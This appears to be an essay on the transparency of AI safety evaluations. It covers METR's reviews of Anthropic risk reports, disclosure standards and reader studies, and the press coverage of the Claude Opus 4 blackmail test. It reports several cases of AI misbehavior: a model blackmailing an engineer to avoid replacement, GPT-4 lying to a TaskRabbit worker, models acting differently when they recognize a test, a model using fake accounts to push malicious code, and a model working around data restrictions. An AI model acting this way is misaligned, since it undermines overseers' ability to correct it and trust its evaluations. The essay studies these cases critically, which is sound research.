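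METR, the evaluation group that produces the time horizon estimates, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

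METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models well behaved. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

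These two judgments are compatible, because a person can think that a model is probably safe and also that the tests would have looked much the same if it were dangerous. METR's agreement rests on the model's limited ability, an argument that weakens with every improvement in ability, whereas safeguards can carry over to the next model.

Anthropic's argument about unnoticed misalignment shows why confidence is hard to justify. The company relies on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and an assessment of their behavior. It says some of these make misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", yet it concludes from all four that misalignment is "very unlikely". Whether that follows depends on how independent the four are. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a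 model is misaligned, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the odds that the model is sound become 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment is about 1%. If all four share one blind spot and so count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1 and the chance is 25%.

In the internal version, METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples, but the omission still gave public readers too favorable a picture, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

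Reviews can also lead developers to revise their documents. METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It then reviewed a revised version, which it expected Anthropic to publish (METR, 2026).

### More access, less evidence in public

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms under which a team from METR has access similar to an employee's and METR publishes the results of its assessments. The first assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

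| | Misalignment review, October 20 | Research speed-up assessment, November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto it or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
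| What METR could disclose about redactions | That there were none | That Anthropic had made them, and whether findings depended on them |

METR learned more under the new terms, but readers could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers, the concern about rivals that Ding modeled. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which is better than an unmarked omission.

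*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one known difference between the public and internal versions of the risk report. The public version called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than a factor of two. The internal version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.2.

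In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early for outsiders to review the evidence in private and publish a verdict. An auditor can verify a claim when a field has agreed on what to measure, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Even if the reviewers are perfectly honest and independent, private review keeps other researchers from using the evidence to develop better methods.

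Critics also question METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of the staff, and that METR has too few people for the job.

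METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't show what happens in the hardest cases. Under the terms of the October 20 review, Anthropic could have blocked a damning review, and the public might never have known it existed. If a developer can block the worst reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set. The new terms reduce this danger by letting METR disclose redactions, but they give METR no power over Anthropic's decisions.

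### What an outside report should disclose

Readers can weigh such concerns only if the report describes the arrangement. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard list of details to report, either in a separate document or in a section of a system card. They based the list on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. They also scored 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outsiders from 2023 to 2025, on a scale of 0 (nothing on the subject) to 2 (a full account).

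| Subject | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they tested | The version, the purpose, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How they tested | The methods and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the testers could see, whether safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
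| Integrity | How the testers were chosen and paid, their conflicts of interest, and the terms of their contract | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to report errors | 1.10 |

Reports scored well on describing tests but badly on describing the relationship between tester and developer. Only seven of the 20 specified the testers' access or resources. Only three, all from developers, disclosed anything about integrity, and they mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide human comparison scores. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on integrity, although it matters most for these reports. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so they don't show that any of these groups had a conflict of interest. The sample is also small and predates METR's recent statements.

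A negative result is more informative when testers had more access to the model. If they found nothing dangerous in two days with the public version, a reader learns little about what a determined attacker could do in a month. The same result is much more reassuring if they had the unfiltered version and plenty of computing power.

A tester that depends on a developer for income has a reason not to offend it. Staufer and colleagues also warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve because evaluators of closed models need access from the developer. The experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* pointed out that developers grant this access voluntarily.

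Staufer and colleagues place contract terms and nondisclosure agreements, which usually determine the right to publish, under integrity. A useful statement of these terms would specify whether the developer could block the report, remove parts of it, or only comment, and whether the testers could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement. It gives the dates of the assessment and says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

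None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings out of date. A more capable model, for example, would make METR's review of the misalignment section out of date. An official who relied on METR's agreement that risk was low would need to know when to stop relying on it.

A completed audit card still consists of claims by the people who wrote it. Staufer and colleagues note that other fields deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits. They also note that filling in a card takes time from testers who often have little to spare.

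### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness can mislead even independent testers who have full access and the right to publish. In its GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI disclosed an increase in evaluation awareness, which makes GPT-6.2 Astra's behavior harder to compare with GPT-6 Astra's.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 4% of tasks when they think the task is real, and never when they recognize a test. The older model recognizes 20% of tests, so testers see misbehavior in 0.8 × 4% = 3.2% of tests. The newer model recognizes 80%, so testers see it in 0.2 × 4% = 0.8%. The newer model appears to misbehave a quarter as often, although the two behave the same in real use. An outsider who repeats the test will also find about 0.8%. Running ten times as many tasks would narrow the confidence interval around 0.8%, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 4%.

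When a developer's results match an outsider's, the match is weaker evidence of how a model behaves than of what it can do. A model may follow the rules in a test because it knows it is being tested. Solving a hard mathematics problem shows ability whether or not the model knew about the test, although a model can hide its ability by deliberately doing badly.

A developer and an outside tester have already disagreed about how to explain the same result. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. In one evaluation, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the two organizations disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they recognized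 that they were being evaluated. Customers will see the improvement too if it comes from training, but they may not if it comes from the models recognizing evaluations.

In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's evidence of good behavior (METR 2026). Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra raises the related concern that a developer's training may simply have taught a model to do well on the published alignment tests.

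Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, and compare its behavior in tasks where it mentions one with its behavior in other tasks. This comparison fails if the model recognizes a test without writing that it has. More realistic tests help until models learn to recognize those too. Records of models' real work are better evidence on this point because there was no test to recognize, but developers hold those records and outsiders need permission to read them.

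## Studies of how readers use evaluation documents

Even a complete and accurate system card informs people only if they read it and draw the right conclusions. There seems to be no published experiment in which journalists, officials or members of the public read a frontier system card and then answered questions about what it shows. Researchers have instead studied people using short model cards, documents about invented products, and simple accuracy labels. Some of these studies measured only whether people liked a document, which is weak evidence that they understood it.

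### What analysts missed in a standard model card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing basic understanding. They interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no degree-level training in the field. Each analyst thought aloud while exploring the model card for a sentiment classifier, a program that labels a sentence as positive or negative.

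Eight of the 20 analysts could not say correctly what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier and could not predict its outputs. Two thought the underlying language model also classified sentiment, one mistook a dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of the 12 who answered correctly were unsure of their answers. Because the sample was so small, the true share of such analysts who could not describe the model correctly could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

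Some of the confusion arose because the information was split between two cards, one for the underlying model and one for the sentiment version. Readers of frontier system cards could make similar mistakes because one document often covers several models, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card does for Astra and Sol.

The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card that charted the model's performance on different groups of sentences and showed a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result. Analysts could also type in their own sentences and dispute the model's answers. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, though four complained of too much information. The comparison is biased toward the interactive card because everyone saw it second, after spending time on the same model. The card also had plainer language and a better layout. Crisan and colleagues credit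 much of the benefit to those changes, which a developer could also make in an ordinary document.

Neither card helped much with ethics and safety. One analyst asked how anyone would know which uses were "unintended". Another thought "bias" was a technical term for a model fitting its training data too closely, unrelated to discrimination. Two worried that more guidance on ethics would give readers a false sense of security. The original 2018 model card had sections on intended uses and ethical considerations, so this is a problem with the format as well as with one example of it.

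Experts can misread a model card. Crisan and colleagues interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. One thought the model did well on a particular group until noticing how few examples the score was based on.

### Short cards and long reports

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system and measured how well people could work with it compared with a longer report containing similar information. The 235 participants, all in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people chosen to resemble the country's population.

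Each participant read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, one that recognized customers' faces at the checkout and one that read license plates in the parking lot. They read the card for one system and the report for the other. After each document, they wrote an email for or against the system it described. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

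| Measure | Developers: card / report | Compliance experts: card / report | Public: card / report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 67 / 59 | 69 / 58 | 63 / 49 |
| Email quality, out of 5 | 3.53 / 2.17 | 3.59 / 2.31 | 2.92 / 1.91 |
| Arguments per email | 3.53 / 2.61 | 3.26 / 2.95 | 2.34 / 1.57 |
| Time to read and write | 6 min 5 s / 7 min 40 s | 7 min 24 s / 9 min 55 s | 5 min 26 s / 6 min 34 s |
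| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card. It raised developers' average email score by more than a standard deviation, yet only 58% of them preferred it. Some participants distrusted the card because it was so simple. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

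The email scores don't show that participants understood the systems correctly. Graders scored the emails on context, recommendation, risks, mitigations and clarity, but not separately on factual accuracy. Participants could recommend or reject either system, so there was no right answer. The card also presented risks and mitigations side by side, which made it easy to mention both.

The result is still relevant to system cards because most people read only a summary, and it suggests that a good summary can serve them better than the full document. But Bogucka and colleagues wrote both documents themselves and kept the content similar. A developer's summary may leave out something important. For example, OpenAI dropped the reference to the limits of the evidence from its separate overview of GPT-6 Astra.

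### Whether people act sensibly on a score

In an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and earned money for each correct one. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

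Some participants saw an accuracy score for every system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, like a model that does well on a benchmark and poorly in real use. What a high score meant therefore depended on how many bad systems were on offer. With three bad systems, eight systems had high scores and seven of those were good, so the chance that a high-scoring system would give the right answer was

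7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 15% ≈ 81%.

Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The best choice for such a person was as follows:

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 good, 1 bad | 81% | Delegate |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 bad | 65% | Delegate |
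| 9 | 1 good, 3 bad | 34% | Decide alone |

The scores helped people avoid bad systems, which raised people's earnings when three or six of the ten systems were bad. The benefit shrank when nine were bad, which is when a high score was most misleading. Publishing the scores changed which systems people chose but not how often they delegated.

Another group also saw a second score that showed which systems were truly good. They understood it well enough to avoid the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to a good one and earned about 20% less than if they had always done so. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason they didn't make full use of the disclosure.

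These labels were much simpler than a system card. They appeared next to the choice, and participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct. No developer decided whether to publish, so unlike the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, this one didn't test how readers interpret nondisclosure.

### Whether detailed cards change what people download

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards and downloads on Hugging Face. In October 2022, about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

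Developers of popular models may simply put more work into documentation, so this pattern doesn't show that good cards attract users. To investigate the cause, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote the cards. The researchers measured the change in average weekly downloads from the three weeks before the cards were added to the three weeks after, and subtracted the change for 92 similar models that received no new card. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

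Downloads of the first 26 models to get new cards rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group, so those cards had no visible effect. Downloads of the other 16 models, which got their cards a week later, rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both batches, and the data for the comparison models cover the same holiday.

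The design can support a causal conclusion only if downloads in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is plausible because Liang and colleagues chose both groups by the same criteria. But they don't say they assigned models to the groups at random, and they call for larger randomized studies. Because only the smaller batch showed an effect, the evidence that cards increase downloads is weak. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), leaves out the experiment.

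Even a reliable increase would not prove that users had read or understood the cards, because a longer page may just be easier to find in a search. An increase is also not always a good sign, since a card that clearly describes a model's weaknesses should discourage some users.

### What policy readers need

Between February and April 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues held interviews for *Evaluation Cards*, the public database of test results. They spoke with people who use evaluations in government, industry and civil society. The paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in some places and ten in others, and its table lists 12 people.

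Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a test, which requires the exact settings. Most of the policy participants raised this too. All the policy participants said that policy readers have little time and need clear takeaways, and all wanted to know who had reported a result, particularly whether it was the developer. They were also the main group to ask whether the documentation was good enough to support a decision.

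The tool therefore presents the same facts in a research view and a summary view. If a developer hasn't disclosed a test's settings, the research view lists the missing fields, while the summary view includes a sentence explaining that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. The summary view also gives each benchmark's purpose, main caveat and intended use.

These interviews provide little evidence about officials who don't work on evaluations. Of the five people with policy roles, three ran or led evaluations at government agencies. The other two were a policy assistant in Europe and the head of policy at a nonprofit. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and seven of the 12 were in North America. Several participants praised the tool, but they were speaking to the people who built it, and the researchers had yet to test its usability systematically. Bogucka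 and colleagues cite research by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that technical documentation often fails to match the decisions that regulators and civil society groups have to make, or to explain what a risk would mean in practice.

The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the tool, warns readers in its guide for policymakers not to treat a missing value as a low score. This advice is sensible for a database with many gaps of its own, but it could make readers too trusting if they applied it to a developer's system card, since unraveling depends on their skepticism about missing results. Under the guide, readers can still report that a model has no safety results in the database, which draws attention to the gap without guessing the score.

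### How to test understanding directly

In a simple experiment on system cards, researchers could randomly assign readers to the full GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's separate overview, or a version of that overview that adds the missing reference to the limits of the evidence. All readers would then answer the same questions, such as whether the tests rule out the possibility that the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

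The researchers would need about 350 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct answers. They could easily recruit that many members of the public online. Finding hundreds of legislators' aides or technology reporters would be much harder, so evidence about those readers may continue to come from interviews.

### Lessons from restaurant hygiene grades

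Other fields have better evidence on disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, and the economists Jin and Leslie studied the change in 2003. Erlei and colleagues summarize research on such grades and report that making them prominent improved restaurants' practices and shifted customers toward restaurants with higher grades.

A hygiene grade is much easier to use than a system card. It is a single letter on a scale that applies to every restaurant, a government inspector assigns it, and customers see it as they decide where to eat. A restaurant with a poor grade can't publish something more flattering instead. The Los Angeles result is therefore more relevant to a short, compulsory label from an independent tester than to a long report by a developer.

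Simple public ratings can also backfire. Erlei and colleagues note that report cards in healthcare led to risk selection, in which hospitals or doctors protect their ratings by avoiding the patients most likely to do badly. An AI developer with a similar label could train its models for the tests behind it and neglect dangers those tests don't cover.

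## How the press reports evaluation findings

Few people read system cards, so journalists largely determine which findings everyone else hears about. One finding from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, 2025, drew enough coverage that many press accounts of it can be compared with the original.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) is about 120 pages long and includes the company's first broad assessment of whether a model has harmful aims or habits that its developer didn't intend. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for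 its goals.

Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also used blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called extreme actions like blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It also said the model nearly always described openly what it was doing. Anthropic concluded that the worrying behavior in its tests did not amount to a major new risk.

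The 84% rate and the word "rare" are compatible because the rate applies only when every condition of the scenario holds. Suppose in one workplace in 100,000, a model had evidence that it would soon be replaced, knew a secret about the person responsible, and had no other way to object. If the model behaved as it did in the test, it would attempt blackmail in about eight workplaces per million. Nobody knows how often such conditions occur in real use.

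### Five news reports compared

The headlines presented the test differently. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* described an ability. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* used the present tense, as if the behavior were habitual. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) used the past tense, as if reporting an event. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) made a prediction about the reader. Semafor's short item *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) shows that a headline had room for the main qualification, that the blackmail occurred in simulations.

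The articles themselves were more careful than their headlines:

| Detail in the system card | BBC | Axios | Nolan | Fox Business | Shibu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company or emails were fictional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model was told to consider long-term consequences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It had only two options | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rate was 84% | "Often" | "On multiple occasions" | "In most" scenarios | Yes | Yes |
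| It preferred ethical means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extreme actions were rare | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Reporters made several errors by dropping a qualifier or joining two separate findings. Fox Business wrote that the model's "concerning behavior" led Anthropic to release it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards in the company's safety framework. Anthropic actually did so because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Axios correctly reported.

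Fox Business also reported that Apollo Research found Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other model Apollo had studied. But Apollo had tested an early version that was much too willing to follow harmful instructions, and Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. Axios kept the word "early" but wrote that the model "can conceal intentions", which fits Apollo's results better than the open behavior Anthropic saw in the final version. Shibu called the 84% rate "much higher" than for previous models, although Anthropic gave no figures for those models.

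### Findings that got less attention

None of the five reports mentioned the trial that Anthropic used to help decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, though every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered the result too close to that limit and added the safeguards.

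Anthropic wrote that its most concerning observations involved a different problem, the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Early versions tried to buy stolen identities and find nuclear material on a simulated black market. Of the five reports, only Nolan's covered this. She wrote that Anthropic had largely solved the problem by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Anthropic said the omission was probably not the only cause and that it had also needed several other changes.

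The reports also left out that, with safeguards on, 11% of prompt injection attacks on the model succeeded in tests of computer use. A company deciding whether to let the model read its email would have learned more from that figure than from the blackmail test.

### How a test became an incident

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of similar scenarios. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his programming blog, that the study covered 16 models and that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' warning that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Real deployments usually offer more alternatives.

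Later that month, AFP reported in a story carried by Fortune (2025) that Claude 4 had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". The headline mentioned stress tests, and the text later explained that such behavior appeared only in extreme scenarios, but the opening did not mention that the engineer and the affair were fictional. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a HuffPost story on the test, *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025). By May 2026, Futurism was calling the test "the blackmail incident" in Vermes's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (2026).

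### The cause and the training changes

That article responded to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of why the model had behaved this way. The researchers considered three possible explanations: Anthropic's safety training had encouraged the behavior by mistake, training for other skills had done so, or the safety training had failed to cover such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had been chat conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

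The researchers then compared ways to fix the problem, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. Its rate of misbehavior, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), was 22%. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

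In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI itself never faced temptation. The dataset worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

News coverage simplified these findings too. Vermes wrote that Anthropic was blaming the internet, and quoted a company post on X that traced the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The post added that the company's later training had made the behavior neither worse nor better. Kutasov and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap in Anthropic's own training. The company's post had already simplified the findings, and Vermes simplified them further.

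The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had eliminated the behavior from its production models, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence, because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training can lower the measured rate without making a model much safer in general. In situations unlike those it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

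A score of zero on this test also does not rule out other misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure in leading companies' models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### An older finding and a newer one

A similar story had spread two years before the blackmail test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

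Many retellings suggested that GPT-4 had done all this on its own. The testers later explained that a researcher had operated the web browser for it. OpenAI also wrote in its card that, in preliminary tests, the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

The two stories misled people in different ways. The model did lie to a real TaskRabbit worker, so it was fair to report the lie as an event, but the retellings exaggerated the model's independence. In the blackmail test, the model chose its own action, but the victim was fictional. Reporters in 2025 also had more information, because Anthropic stated how often the behavior occurred and explained the limits of its scenario, while OpenAI had told a single anecdote.

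A November 2026 finding on evaluation awareness, from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, is harder to turn into a news story. An AI judge, helped by tools that read the model's internal activity, scored transcripts of automated behavior tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to shape a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) pointed out that the card gives little or no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

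This finding matters more than the blackmail test to anyone deciding how far to trust a developer's results on behavior, but it makes a less dramatic news story because it has no victim or dialogue. It would also be easy to misreport. In an earlier test, in 2025, Anthropic found signs of awareness in only 5 of 414 transcripts for Claude Opus 4 (1.2%). That figure isn't comparable with the newer 43%, because the earlier test counted only suspicions that the model put into words. A chart showing a rise from 1.2% to 43% would therefore look alarming but be misleading.

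### What readers came to believe

The articles show what a careful reader could have learned and where qualifications disappeared, but not how many people came to think that Claude had blackmailed a real engineer or whether an official changed a policy because of it. Some people may have seen only a headline, and others may have read several reports that corrected one another. These examples are also unusual because they concern the findings that drew the most attention.

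Researchers could measure the belief directly in a survey by showing randomly chosen people either Semafor's headline or Entrepreneur's, then asking them whether the engineer existed and how likely the model would be to blackmail an ordinary user. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the immediate effect of the wording, but not how long it lasts.

### Whether headlines punish or reward disclosure

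In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published five days after the launch of Claude Opus 4, Goldman (2025) argued that the reaction to the model's system card could make other companies disclose less. Social media users had attacked Anthropic over another result in the card, in which the model reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities in some tests. People had said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Goldman also pointed to late and missing cards from Google and OpenAI, but the blackmail stories came later, so they can't have caused those delays and omissions.

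Others think alarming findings help the company. Vermes accused Anthropic of "reputational alchemy", turning its model's bad behavior into hype. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Stratechery sympathized with people who regard the company's warnings as marketing. Its main example was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. Two months later, Anthropic released a version with safeguards. The safeguards could justify that change, so the example doesn't establish the company's motive.

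A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail test was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is direct evidence that Anthropic wanted the test to be memorable, so reporters didn't create all of the drama. But wanting to persuade officials that a risk is real is different from wanting to sell a product, even if the same story can do both.

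In terms of the economic models described earlier, the two sides disagree about whether a developer loses or gains by publishing bad news. The answer could differ by company. A developer known for caution may gain from publishing a frightening result, while a competitor that published a similar one would only be embarrassed. If so, alarming coverage would widen the gap between developers that disclose a lot and those that disclose little.

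A third view is that the coverage showed disclosure working as intended. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that behavior like this justifies robust safety testing. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at the company, told Goldman that publishing its safety standards puts pressure on every lab to improve. Events partly support them. Reporters questioned executives about the finding on launch day, further research found the behavior in other companies' models, and Anthropic published an explanation and training changes a year later. However, Anthropic had found the problem through its own tests and might have fixed it without publicity.

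The largest American developers have kept disclosing bad results despite the headlines. In September 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) covered new findings from OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic said that the effects were minimal and that it planned to publish such reports more often. Unlike the blackmail, these actions affected real organizations. Both companies already disclose a lot, so their persistence is little evidence of how headlines affect developers that have yet to start.

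### People who read the whole card

A few specialists read entire cards and summarize them for others. Three days after Claude Opus 4 launched, Willison (2025), in *System Card*, covered the blackmail test and much that the news reports had missed. He called the prompt injection results "really bad", since even 99% is a failing grade in application security. He also reported improvements, such as a 67% fall in one form of cheating on programming tasks. Willison enjoyed the strange parts too, and called the self-preservation findings "proper science fiction", but he presented them alongside the card's other findings.

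Mowshowitz writes much longer analyses, with extensive quotations and his own objections. In November 2026, he wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he now concentrates on what is new (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ten days later, in his post on GPT-6.2, he said he had tried to skip whatever looked as expected. This suits people who follow every release, but an official who reads only one post could miss a weakness that has persisted through several models, because Mowshowitz may leave it out as no longer new.

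In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) saw the need for such long analyses as a sign of how difficult the cards have become. For their newsletter, Free Systems, they collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and related documents, which would take 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. They then tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

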